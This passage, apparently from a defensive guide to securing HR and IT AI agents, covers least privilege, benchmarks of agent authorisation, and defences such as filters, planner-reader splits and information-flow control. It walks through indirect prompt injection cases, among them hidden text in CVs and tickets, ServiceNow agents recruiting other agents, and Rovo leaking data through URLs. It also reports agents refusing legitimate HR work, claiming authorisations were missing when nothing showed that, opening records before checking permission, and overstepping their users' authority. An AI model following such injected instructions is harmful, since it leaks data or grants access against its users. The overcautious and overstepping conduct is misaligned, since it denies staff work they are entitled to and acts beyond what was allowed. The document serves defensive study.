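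Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. Reyes may need only to edit the import settings for a week, and a good agent would suggest that limit to Cole. The agent itself should also have only the tools for its job, unlike the ServiceNow example agent that could create a record in any table. In the simulated company that Yu and colleagues built, the three agents that ruled on requests could read the submitted documents but had no tools for changing company systems, so none of them could carry out a request it had approved.

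People tend to accumulate access when they change jobs. If Helen moves from purchasing to accounts payable, someone will add her new permissions right away because she can't work without them. Keeping her old ones inconveniences nobody, but she might then be able to create a supplier and also approve a payment to it, a combination neither job allows.

Suppose each job in the company needs 15 group memberships, five shared by all employees and ten specific to the job. After three moves without any removals, Helen belongs to 45 groups and needs 15. An agent that works with her permissions can use all 45, so giving it her permissions is only as safe as the company's record-keeping. An agent could help by comparing her groups with those her new job needs whenever HR records a move, and removing the ones she no longer needs after a short handover.

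### A rule in the instructions and the same rule in the tool

The company can write its rule about contractors in the agent's instructions, or program it into the tool that grants access.

The agent has the rule in its instructions when it reads Cole's message, which adds that Ines Duarte, the system's owner, is happy with the plan. A careful model checks the help-desk records for Duarte's approval, but a less careful one accepts Cole's claim, particularly as he says the import must run tonight, and calls the tool that grants roles. The directory allows this because the agent's account may grant any role, and Reyes becomes an administrator. Cole may believe what he wrote if Duarte said something encouraging to him.

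When the tool enforces the rule, the model supplies only Reyes's name, the role, the system and an end date. The tool takes Cole's identity from his login session. It looks up the owner in the company's list of systems, the approval in the help-desk records and the contract dates in the HR system. It finds no approval, rejects the call and returns the reason. The agent can then ask Duarte to approve the request, and if she does, the same call succeeds. Nothing Cole writes can change the result, because the tool never reads his message.

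*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls policies that exist only in a prompt "Pretty Please" policies, and recommends against them wherever a company can state the rule exactly and enforce it in software. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which are common tools for building agents. By default, all of them limited which tools an agent could call, but none checked whether the values in a call were authorised. A developer who relies on those defaults and gives an agent a tool for granting roles has therefore allowed it to grant roles without specifying which ones or to whom.

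The enforced rule also has to cover every route to the same result. If the tool blocks a request to make Reyes an administrator, an agent trying to be helpful might instead add him to a group whose members are administrators, or reset an existing administrator's password for him. The rule is better enforced in the directory than in any single tool, because every change of access has to pass through the directory.

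Enforcement works best when the facts that decide a request are in records. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes an enforcement system whose published airline rules searched the conversation for listed keywords, so a customer who used different words could get a different result. A tool that searched Cole's message for "the owner has approved" would be worse, since anyone can type those words.

In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared telling a model about permissions with enforcing them. They tested ten models in April and May 2026 on 135 pairs of requests in a fictional consulting firm, where only the head of strategy may use HR files. Each pair contained the same request, once authorised and once not. In a third of the pairs, a logged-in user made the request directly, as Cole does. In the rest, the request was in a document the agent read. A model passed a pair only if it carried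 out the authorised request and not the unauthorised one.

| What the model received | Unauthorised requests not carried out | Authorised requests completed | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about permissions | 40% | 61% | 6% |
| A list of permissions | 83% | 61% | 46% |
| The list, plus a label showing who wrote each document | 86% | 63% | 49% |
| List and labels, with software blocking every unauthorised call | 100% | 63% | 63% |

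Without information about permissions, the two requests in a pair looked identical to the model, so the 6% is due to chance. Telling the models about permissions helped a great deal, but they still carried out about one in seven unauthorised requests. The 100% in the last row is true by design, because Siu and colleagues calculated that row from the runs in the row above by assuming that software had blocked every improper call.

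The column for authorised requests hardly changes, because blocking software can stop a call but can't make the model attempt one. The models failed to complete more than a third of the requests they should have carried out. In an audit of 500 such failures, 22% were refusals because the material was sensitive, with reasons such as "this is HR data". In another 12%, the output stated that an authorisation was missing when nothing in the input indicated this. An HR agent handles sensitive material all day, so refusals of the first kind could block a lot of legitimate work. The test setup caused some of the failures, for example by ending a run after five turns, and newer models may do better.

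### The same request in two versions of a company

Cole's agent has to find the deciding facts itself, whereas the models in SudoBench got the permissions in their instructions. *DeputyBench* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested whether agents can find such facts in company records, and counted it as a violation if an agent read something it should not have while looking.

Each of the 100 tasks has two versions of a simulated company. Both versions have the same policies and tools, and in 98 of the tasks the agent also receives the same information at the start. The versions differ in a record that the agent has to look up, which makes the request authorised in one version and unauthorised in the other. To pass a task, the agent must complete the work in the authorised version and do nothing forbidden in the unauthorised one, so an agent that always refuses or always complies scores zero. Software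 scores each run from the log of tool calls and the final state of the systems, without relying on what the agent reports.

In one task, an agent for paying invoices receives a request to pay a new recipient. Company policy allows the agent to pay the recipient or open the confidential record with the bank details only if somebody has verified the recipient. A good agent reads the policy, checks the verification and stops if it has failed. A hastier agent requests the policy and the confidential record at the same time, sees that verification has failed and refuses to pay. The refusal is correct, but the agent has already read a record it had no right to open.

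An agent handling Cole's request could make the same mistake if it opened Reyes's personnel file to find the contract dates before checking whether Reyes works for Cole.

Zhao and Lin tested 11 model configurations in October and November 2026. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 59.8% of the pairs, and the worst passed 10.3%. Four scored below 25%, the rate for an agent that decided by tossing a coin and always finished the work it accepted.

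Most violations happened before the agent had the facts it needed. Of the 1,115 violations in unauthorised versions, 78.3% were premature reads, in which the agent opened a protected record before checking the condition for opening it. About four in five of these happened in the agent's first step. Another 12.4% were changes or disclosures made before the agent had enough evidence. The remaining 9.3% were wrong decisions by an agent that had already found the relevant facts. These shares depend on the choice of tasks, since 42 of the 100 tasks restrict what the agent may read.

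Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra had almost the same score but failed in opposite ways.

| | Gemini 4 Neon | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs passed, all 100 tasks | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| Pairs passed, 42 tasks that restrict reading | 10.3% | 72.2% |
| Pairs passed, other 58 tasks | 94.8% | 50.9% |
| Unauthorised versions: only read a protected record | 34.3% | 5.7% |
| Unauthorised versions: took a forbidden action or disclosed data | 0.0% | 2.0% |
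| Authorised versions: completed the work | 91.7% | 66.8% |
| Authorised versions: refused or put off the work | 7.3% | 31.8% |

Neon searched widely and often opened protected records before or while reading the policy, so it usually found the facts it needed and made the right decision. Astra read the policy before acting in 93% of its runs, but often stopped before it reached the record that would have shown the request was authorised. In 58% of its failures on authorised work, it never looked at that record.

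Whether Neon or Astra is safer depends on how much harm a premature read does. In an HR system, the record might be a colleague's medical note or salary, and the agent can't undo having read it. But if the agent never passes the contents on, the harm is much smaller than from an improper administrator grant. If Zhao and Lin had ignored violations that consisted only of reading, Neon would have scored 92.7% and Astra 64.8%. They argue for counting them because under least privilege, any access beyond what the task needs is a violation. That is reasonable for confidential records, although a company choosing a model should look at these violations separately from the others.

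The overall scores are a poor guide to everyday performance because Zhao and Lin used trial runs with models to choose difficult tasks. After seeing the results for all 11 configurations, they also replaced five of the easier tasks with five that no model had passed, which lowered the scores by one to five percentage points. The tasks cover general business work, such as payments, customer accounts and data exports, with no separate category for HR.

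### What happens when somebody names the checks

Zhao and Lin wrote a separate set of tasks and fixed its contents before running any model on them, so the results could not influence which tasks were included. On the 12 tasks that did not restrict what the agent could read, all four models tested passed every pair. The agents tried each of the other 12, which did restrict reading, with the request alone, with a short checklist, and with the full policy and the deciding records in the prompt. The checklist, which averaged about 63 words, included the relevant policy and the conditions to confirm but left out whether those conditions were met.

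| Pairs passed on the 12 tasks that restrict reading | Request alone | Checklist added | Full policy and records added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 86.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 58.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 30.6% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

The models could evidently find the records and apply the rules, but without the checklist they often missed the need to check something before opening a record. For Cole's request, the checklist might require the agent to confirm the owner's approval, the contract dates and Cole's relationship to Reyes before opening anything else.

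The evidence for the checklist is promising but limited. Zhao and Lin tested it on just twelve tasks, and only Doubao-Seed's improvement remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. They did not test a general instruction to check authorisation first, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from naming specific checks. An HR or IT department could probably write checklists for its most common requests, but the agent would still have to work out what to check for unusual ones.

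A department that can name the checks can often program them into the tool too. The checklist would then mainly save time, because the agent could use it to get Duarte's approval before calling the tool and avoid a rejected call.

### Enforcement, judgement and refused work

Enforced rules should decide whether Reyes gets the access. Even the best models in these tests made mistakes that a simple lookup would have prevented, and an attacker can keep trying different stories until one works. Zhao and Lin similarly treat the agent's judgement as one layer of defence and consider authorisation by the business systems still necessary.

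Enforcement also affects which model a company should choose. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 access requests a year, of which 100 are unauthorised, and that it behaves as it did on the 100 difficult tasks. Astra would refuse or put off about 3,150 of the 9,900 legitimate requests, and Neon about 720. If each one takes a member of staff 15 minutes to sort out, Astra would require about 790 hours of staff time a year and Neon about 180. Without enforcement, the company gets some protection for the extra 610 hours, because Astra would improperly open protected records in about six of the 100 unauthorised cases and Neon in about 34. But if the HR system blocks access to a record until the conditions are met, Neon's premature attempts to read it fail, and a company using Astra would spend the extra hours on caution it no longer needs.

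Those hours are probably too high for ordinary work, since none of the four models explicitly refused a legitimate request on the separate set of tasks. But refusals can also weaken security. Cole's import has to run tonight, and if the agent keeps turning down requests like his, he may share his password with Reyes, which no access rule will detect.

Judgement is most useful for questions the rules don't settle. Software can confirm that Duarte approved the request, but it can't easily determine that repairing an import doesn't require an administrator. It also can't always determine what the requester wanted. If Duarte herself asks the agent to find out why Reyes can't run the import, the agent might make him an administrator to solve the problem. A rule that checks only her authority would allow this because she is entitled to approve the change, even though she asked for a diagnosis.

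Agents overstep like this fairly often. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four models on 286 tasks based on real cases in which an agent had done more than its user authorised. They left the unauthorised actions possible to see whether the agents would hold back by themselves. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%). Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%).

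Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Asking may not be what prevents overstepping, because the agents that ask may simply be more careful. But a question is little trouble when the change is as serious as adding an administrator, while for a free software licence that anyone may have, it would only be a nuisance. The company could therefore make the tool ask the user to confirm serious changes, so that asking doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

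Enforced rules can be wrong as well. If Duarte has left the company but is still listed as the owner of the purchasing system, the tool will reject every request for that system, even legitimate ones. *Sapien* (2026) describes software that checks each of an agent's tool calls against a policy and shows the agent the policy that applies. This may help the agent find another permitted way to do the task when a faulty policy blocks the first one. If Cole's request is refused with "no approval from Ines Duarte" rather than just "access denied", the agent can find out that she has left and pass the problem to someone who can correct the list. However, an attacker who sees the reason also learns which record to forge or whom to impersonate, so perhaps only requesters who have logged in should get the full explanation.

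A company could also tell the agent that the system will block any improper call, so that it might stop refusing legitimate work just because the files are sensitive. Siu and colleagues did not test this, since the models in their calculation had no information about the blocking. It could backfire if the agent relied on a check that nobody had built, so the company would first have to confirm that the blocking rule covers every tool the agent can call.

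## Instructions hidden in tickets, CVs and email

An attacker can misuse an agent without talking to it by writing instructions into a ticket, CV or email. The agent then follows them when it reads that material for somebody else. This is called indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker types the commands to the agent, as the simulated attacker did in the SEA tests that combined deception with injected commands.

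Checking who made the request doesn't help against hidden instructions, because the requester is genuine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to send the last month of internal messages to the attacker. If the attack works, an agent that a user has asked to summarise the inbox also forwards those messages. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the user and can send the same email to a thousand people.

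Ordinary help-desk software stores a ticket's text and never runs it as a command, but a language model receives its instructions and the ticket as one stream of text. Developers can label the two parts and train the model to obey only its instructions, but it may still follow commands hidden in the ticket.

### Who can put text in front of an agent

Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for its user. HR and IT agents do both, and much of what they read comes from people with fewer permissions than the agent. Applicants send CVs, suppliers send invoices, and any employee can open a ticket. Many companies also accept tickets from outside. In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) found many companies' support portals with an ordinary Google search.

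An applicant could hide instructions in a CV by writing them in white text on a white page, which the agent would read but a recruiter wouldn't see. If the agent can search HR records and send email, the applicant might tell it to email them the salaries of the team they hope to join. If it can only score applications, the applicant might tell it to give them the top score. The second attack does less damage but is harder to block with permissions, because the agent is allowed to give high scores.

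### From a support ticket to an access change

In a hypothetical case, somebody with a guest account at Helen Marsh's company opens a ticket through the supplier portal. They complain about an unpaid invoice and add hidden text telling any AI agent that reads the ticket to make the guest account an administrator of the purchasing system. The next morning Nadia Khan, an IT administrator, asks the help-desk agent to sort the new tickets by urgency.

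| What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| The ticket arrives through the portal | a filter removes invisible text or flags instructions meant for an agent |
| The agent starts work with Khan's roles | the company runs this task from an account that can only read tickets and set their priority |
| The agent reads the ticket and treats the hidden text as part of its task | the model ignores the text, or a second model without tools reads the ticket instead |
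| The agent looks for a tool that changes group memberships, or for another agent that has one | the company has removed such tools from agents that read outside tickets |
| The agent calls the tool | the tool shows Khan the account and the group, and she refuses |
| The directory receives the change | the directory finds no approval from Ines Duarte, the system's owner, and rejects it |

The restricted account and the directory's rule are the most dependable of these, since neither requires anyone to recognise the attack. Khan might approve the change without reading it, and a filter might miss the text.

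But the directory's rule protects only the directory, so it wouldn't stop the agent from following a hidden instruction to copy another supplier's bank details into its reply. Doing so changes no access rights, and replying to tickets is part of the agent's job. The restricted account helps only if it can't read those bank details.

### ServiceNow agents that recruit other agents

In November, The Hacker News (2025) reported an attack of this kind that AppOmni's Aaron Costello had demonstrated on ServiceNow. ServiceNow's agents can find one another and pass on work that they can't do themselves. Costello put two of the built-in agents on a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One categorized incident tickets, and the other could read, create and update tickets and similar records.

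Costello then created an ordinary user who could open tickets but not read other people's. This user opened a ticket containing instructions to copy in the text of a ticket the user couldn't read, with help from other agents if necessary. When the administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, it recruited the second, which copied the confidential text into the user's ticket. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email data outside the company.

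ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during the attack. The attack worked because the agents ran with the administrator's rights, not those of the person who wrote the ticket. It also required three conditions, all of which ServiceNow's default settings met. The customer's language model had to support recruitment, and both models then on offer did. The two agents had to be in the same team, and ServiceNow automatically grouped agents that shared a channel. Each agent had to be discoverable by the others, and ServiceNow made agents discoverable when an administrator published them.

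ServiceNow confirmed that this behaviour was intentional and clarified its documentation, so customers have to protect themselves. AppOmni recommends putting agents in separate teams by task, so that an agent that reads tickets can't pass tasks to one that edits records. This limits the damage, though staff may need to make two requests for work that used to take one.

AppOmni also recommends running powerful tools in supervised mode, in which a person approves each action. This is more likely to work here than in BodySnatcher, because the confirmation requests go to the administrator rather than the attacker. The administrator asked only for a category and may wonder why an agent wants to edit the ticket. One setting, off by default, makes all of an agent's tools run without supervision if any one of them does. A customer should also check that nobody has turned it on.

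### Demonstrations on Atlassian's software

Waizel and colleagues at the security company Cato Networks had already demonstrated a similar attack in June 2025 on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk software. An outsider submitted a ticket containing instructions. A support engineer then used a Claude model on the ticket through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking language models to tools and data. The model fetched internal data with the engineer's permissions and wrote it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

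This attack needs a portal open to outsiders and a model that can both read internal records and write where the outsider will see the result. Waizel and colleagues suggest blocking MCP calls that add or edit anything, or raising an alert when they occur, which Cato's own product can do. Blocking them would have kept the data out of the ticket, but the engineer would have had to post every legitimate reply by hand. Atlassian warns customers that models connected through MCP are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions".

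In August 2025, Marina Simakov of the security company Zenity showed that an attacker could use a malicious Jira ticket to take over Cursor, a coding agent. Snyk (2025), another security company, attributes the danger to combining untrusted text with an agent that can act and access sensitive data such as credentials. A developer who asks such an agent to fix the problem in a ticket may expose the company's passwords.

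PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published on 5 August 2026, describes an attack on Rovo, Atlassian's AI agent. A user uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. Hidden text in the guide gets Rovo to add the contents of tickets and documents to the end of a web address and open it. The attacker controls the website and reads the data in its logs. Rovo doesn't ask for approval, and the user sees only the suggested ticket updates.

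Turning off web search for the whole company didn't stop this attack, because Rovo could still use its tool for opening web pages. A customer could reasonably have believed that Rovo couldn't send data out with search off. Companies should test such a setting by asking the agent to open a page on a site they control.

PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI suppliers, told Atlassian about the problem on 23 May and says that Rovo was still vulnerable when it published its findings. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on 8 July Atlassian fixed a separate flaw in Rovo that involved links. Against the hidden-text attack, customers could only limit which apps and groups can use Rovo.

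Researchers staged all of these attacks on ServiceNow and Atlassian products, so the attacks show that the method works on real software, but not how often criminals use it. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that IBM puts the average cost of a breach from prompt injection at $5.89 million. This is some indirect evidence that criminals use the method, because IBM studied real breaches and at least a few presumably involved prompt injection. The figure doesn't show whether any of them began with an HR or IT agent.

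### How often current models follow hidden instructions

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents through the material the agents read. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one of these competitions. Gray Swan turned the most transferable attacks into a benchmark, and Anthropic reports results on 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. An attack succeeds if the agent does something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within the number of attempts allowed.

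| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, had an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 did worst when it controlled a computer through the screen, with a rate of 4.1% at 15 attempts. No attack succeeded when it called tools, as an HR agent does.

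These are very good results, but the attacks were fixed in advance. Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, Shade, that improves with practice. It trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer ones, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic tested every model with and without a filter that looks for injected instructions. The table shows the models running with extended reasoning.

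| Model | Successful attempts, no filter | Scenarios broken, no filter | Successful attempts, filter | Scenarios broken, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 has the lowest rate in the first table and nearly the highest in the second, so a company can't pick the safest model from one benchmark. Success rates also varied widely between scenarios. Without the filter, 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If every attempt had had that same chance, 200 attempts would have been enough to break practically any scenario, but nine were never broken. Some tasks are evidently much easier to hijack than others, so a company would learn more from testing its own tasks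 than from an average rate.

Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and that they risk being detected if they keep trying. This is true of an attack on a single company, but an attacker could practise on their own copy of a widely sold product with its default settings, then send the ticket that works best to many customers. Even if each attempt had only a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who sent the same CV to 1,000 companies would expect about one success.

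OpenAI's models also do worse on indirect attacks than on direct ones. Cross reports that in OpenAI's October tests, 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives August success rates against GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect ones. The August figures are averages over attacks, so they are most comparable to Anthropic's rates for a single attempt, but the two companies used different tests.

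These rates depend heavily on the quality of the attacks. OpenAI's latest models have saturated the common tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), so the company trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses that those tests miss. PromptArmor, the security company behind the Rovo demonstration, maintains a harder benchmark of office work called *FrontierBreach* and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test.

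### Filters and missing tools

Filters are the easiest defence to add, because the company doesn't have to change how the agent works. Anthropic's filter cut the success rate of Shade's attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, but Shade still succeeded in 18 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic's coding product adds a second check that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both.

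Help desk tickets are difficult to filter because honest ones often contain hostile text from suspicious emails that employees forward. If the filter deletes these tickets, the security team loses warnings it needs. Holding them for a person to read would be better, though staff would have to keep up with the queue.

Another option is to take powerful tools away from the agent while untrusted text is in its context. Once Khan's agent has opened a supplier's ticket, the software could block it from changing groups, opening web addresses or sending email outside the company. The attack then fails even if the model tries to follow the hidden instructions. But most tickets require some action, and an agent that loses its tools when it reads a ticket can only sort it and pass it on.

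### Separating planning from reading

A company can keep more of the agent's usefulness by dividing the work between two models. One, the planner, receives Khan's request and has the tools, but never receives the text of a ticket. The other, the reader, receives the text but has no tools. For each ticket, the planner gets a category and a level of urgency from the reader, then sorts the list. Hidden instructions could make the reader give a wrong answer, but they could not make it change anyone's access.

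*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) cites two designs of this kind, the Dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL. The main drawback is that the planner can't react to information it didn't request. If a ticket mentions that the whole finance floor has lost its network connection, a single agent might move it to the top, while the planner receives only "network problem, medium". Companies also have to build these fixed roles into the agent, which is harder than adding a filter.

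### Tracking where data came from

The software around an agent can also keep a record of what the agent has read and use it to decide what the agent may do next. Security researchers call this information-flow control. In APPA, the record is a label with two parts: the set *R* of people who may see what the agent has read, and a level of trust *t*. When the agent reads something new, the software combines the two labels:

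(*R*₁, *t*₁) and (*R*₂, *t*₂) become (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, the lower of *t*₁ and *t*₂)

Suppose the agent starts with trusted instructions that all staff may see. It opens an HR record that only HR may see, so *R* shrinks to HR. It then reads a supplier's ticket, and *t* falls to "suspicious". The agent can no longer email all staff, because *R* now includes only HR. It also can't change a group membership, because that tool requires trusted input. The model doesn't control these restrictions, so hidden instructions can't make it ignore the label.

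The label can only become more restrictive, which interferes with legitimate work. If an HR assistant asks the agent to check a record and then send a routine notice to all staff, the software blocks the notice even though it contains nothing from the record. An agent that has read one outside email may be unable to do much for the rest of the session.

APPA's main contribution is a set of ways to recover from such a block:

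- The agent completes a step that the policy requires first, such as logging a clearance before sending contract terms.
- A person or a rule approves that exact call, once.
- Trusted software changes the data, for example by removing personal details.
- The agent does the risky reading in a separate branch, a temporary copy of the conversation that the software discards afterwards.

The branch separates planning from reading only when a task needs it. The main agent first defines the form of the answer, such as a ticket number and one of five categories. The branch then reads the ticket and fills in the form, which does not allow free text. The main agent receives the completed form and keeps access to its tools if the company's policy accepts such answers as trusted.

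APPA checks each call before it runs, using the label the call would produce, and checks the returned data before the model sees it. The first check matters for tools that read and send in one step. If a tool fetches a confidential document and emails it to an outside lawyer, software that checks only the agent's current label will allow the call and detect the problem after the email has been sent.

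### The HR tasks in the APPA tests

Kravchenko and colleagues wrote Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office tasks, ten of which involve an HR system. In one, the agent must find a new employee's onboarding buddy in a confidential file and email the name without revealing anything else. In another, it summarises a whistleblower's complaint for a supervisor without identifying the whistleblower, then sends the whistleblower a confirmation. In a third, it emails several people their performance reviews and must send each review only to the right person. Three tasks contain the attack described in this section. Two use the same forum thread, which contains instructions to send HR records to an attacker, and the other uses a supplier's post designed to extract a full record.

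The researchers ran every task ten times with each of three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Half of the runs included a prompt that encouraged the agent to follow instructions it found in documents. They compared APPA with an open policy and with two set-ups of FIDES, an earlier tracking system. The table combines results from all three models and all 20 tasks, because the paper doesn't give separate rates for HR. A run can both complete its task and break a security rule.

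| Set-up | Runs that completed the task | Runs that broke a security rule |
|---|---|---|
| Open policy | 91.0% | 32.8% |
| FIDES, tracking and blocking | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| FIDES, also hiding untrusted text | 41.0% | 31.2% |
| APPA | 89.2% | 0% |

APPA prevented every breach and lowered the completion rate by only about two percentage points. The loss was small mostly because the agent had ways to recover. With Luna, APPA completed 88.0% of runs, but this fell to 56.5% without branches and to 35.0% when the agent couldn't use the suggested remedies. Neither reduced version allowed a breach, so a company could expect a completion rate of roughly 35% on these tasks from blocking without a good way to recover.

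The comparison with FIDES is much less informative because Kravchenko and colleagues designed the tasks alongside APPA. They also acknowledge that the FIDES policies they tested didn't include many of the rules the tasks depend on, such as those specifying exactly who may receive a document.

Bench-Corp is also weaker evidence about prompt injection than the table suggests, because many of its breaches involve no attacker. In one task, an honest user asks the agent to send a merger brief to the chief financial officer and to the controller, who isn't cleared to see it. With the open policy, prompting the agent to follow instructions in documents raised the breach rate only from 31.3% to 34.3%, so most breaches probably had other causes.

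The second set of tests, AgentThreatBench, is more useful here. Its 24 tasks come from outside the APPA project, and the same kind of prompt raised the success rate of attacks on unprotected agents from 13.1% to 52.2%. With APPA, no attack succeeded in 720 runs. But APPA reduced task completion more than in the first tests, from 90.0% of runs to 70.8%. Some of that drop comes from strict scoring, which rejected correct answers that lacked an exact phrase.

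The 600 Bench-Corp runs produced no breaches, but they repeat the same 20 tasks. If each task counts as one trial, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14% on new tasks. APPA depends on accurate descriptions of what each tool reads and sends. If somebody wrongly describes the payroll export as open to all staff, APPA will let the agent email it to all staff. A company can start by describing the tools that matter most, because APPA blocks a sensitive action when it can't establish where the data came from.

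Even with accurate descriptions, APPA can't check whether an answer from a branch is true. If the form asks for a score from 1 to 10, hidden text in a CV can get the applicant a 10. The branch would keep the applicant from obtaining anyone's salary, but a recruiter would still have to read the CV before trusting the score.

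## Keeping salary data from the wrong people

Someone could get an HR agent to reveal salaries, perhaps through instructions hidden in a CV. The company may never notice, because the leak changes nothing in its systems and no wages go missing.

Salary data helps a thief choose which employees' pay to steal. Suppose each attempt to divert a monthly pay cheque costs the thief $40 and 0.5% of attempts succeed. If employees take home an average of $4,000 a month, the thief loses $20 per attempt on average. With a list of salaries, the thief could target only employees who take home $15,000 a month and make an average of $35 per attempt.

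Criminals can also use payslips for other fraud, such as offering one as proof of income for a loan in the employee's name. An American W-2 form, which gives a year's wages and the employee's Social Security number, contains much of what a criminal needs to claim a false tax refund. Someone who copies the whole company's pay table can threaten to publish it unless the company pays, and the threat is stronger if the table shows that people in the same job earn very different amounts.

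Asking an agent outright for a confidential figure may not work. In a test in *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), an attacker probed an HR assistant for a confidential salary band, and all 15 attempts against each of three models failed. With so few attempts, the true rate at which a model leaks the figure could be as high as about 18%. A company can also leak salary data without an attacker.

### Leaks without an attacker

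Suppose somebody in HR saves a spreadsheet of planned pay rises in a shared folder that the whole company can open. For two years nobody notices it. Then the company installs an agent that searches every file its user is allowed to open. A purchasing analyst asks it about next year's purchasing budget, and the answer includes a colleague's salary. The agent stayed within the analyst's permissions, but those permissions should not have included the spreadsheet. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) points out that files, unlike databases, usually have no access rules for individual parts of their contents, so an agent can read all of any file it can open.

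An agent can leak data in a summary even when the permissions are right. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a recruiting coordinator asked an agent to email an engineering manager about where each job candidate stood. The coordinator was allowed to read the candidates' files, one of which recorded that the candidate had disclosed a 2017 misdemeanour in a background check. The agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, included this in the email, although the manager was entitled only to a summary of hiring status and qualifications. The coordinator had asked for a complete email in the wording of the source documents but had not mentioned the background check. An agent summarising a pay review could disclose salaries in the same way.

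Some agents need pay data to do their jobs, so companies can't keep it from all of them. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists agents that explain payslips, investigate payroll errors and look for pay gaps between groups of staff.

### Three requests for the same salary

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed contextual integrity, the view that a disclosure is proper if it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect to share with a doctor but not with a bank's loan officer. The data is the same in both cases, so marking it "confidential" doesn't determine who should have it.

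Nissenbaum's theory describes a disclosure by five things: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms for sharing it, such as in confidence or for a particular purpose. Changing any of them can make a proper disclosure improper.

Suppose Helen Marsh earns $74,000, and three people ask the company's agent for that figure.

| Who asks, and why | Proper? | What could change the answer |
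|---|---|---|
| Helen, to check her own pay | yes | she asks in a group chat that her colleagues can read |
| David Cole, her manager, to prepare her annual pay review | yes, if managers help set pay | he wants to quote the figure to Owen in a pay negotiation |
| Owen, to find out whether he is underpaid | no | he asks instead for the average pay of people doing the same work |

Ordinary permissions handle Helen's and Owen's requests well enough. Cole's is harder, because if he has permission to see Helen's salary, he can retrieve it for the negotiation as easily as for the review. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels each fact in its tests with both who may see it and whether it is needed for the task. For example, a colleague arranging a meeting may need to know that Helen is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she has a medical appointment.

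Contextual integrity doesn't specify the norms, and reasonable people disagree about them. In *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), three office workers with privacy training judged whether particular items were appropriate to share at work, as a check on the paper's own labels. Any two of them agreed on 81% to 88.5% of the items. A company that lets an agent decide what is normal to share will get some answers that its own staff would dispute, so it should write down its rules on pay.

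### How often agents tell the wrong person

CI-Work (Fu et al., April 2026) measures how well agents separate what a recipient needs from what the recipient shouldn't have. In each of its 125 scenarios, an employee asks an agent to look through email, chats and documents and then send somebody a message. The agent can find four items the message needs and four related ones it should leave out. HR records, including pay, make up 15.6% of the sensitive items.

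The violation rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent disclosed at least one sensitive item, and the leakage rate is the share of all sensitive items that it disclosed. The table covers five of the nine models.

| Model | Violation rate | Leakage rate | Needed items passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
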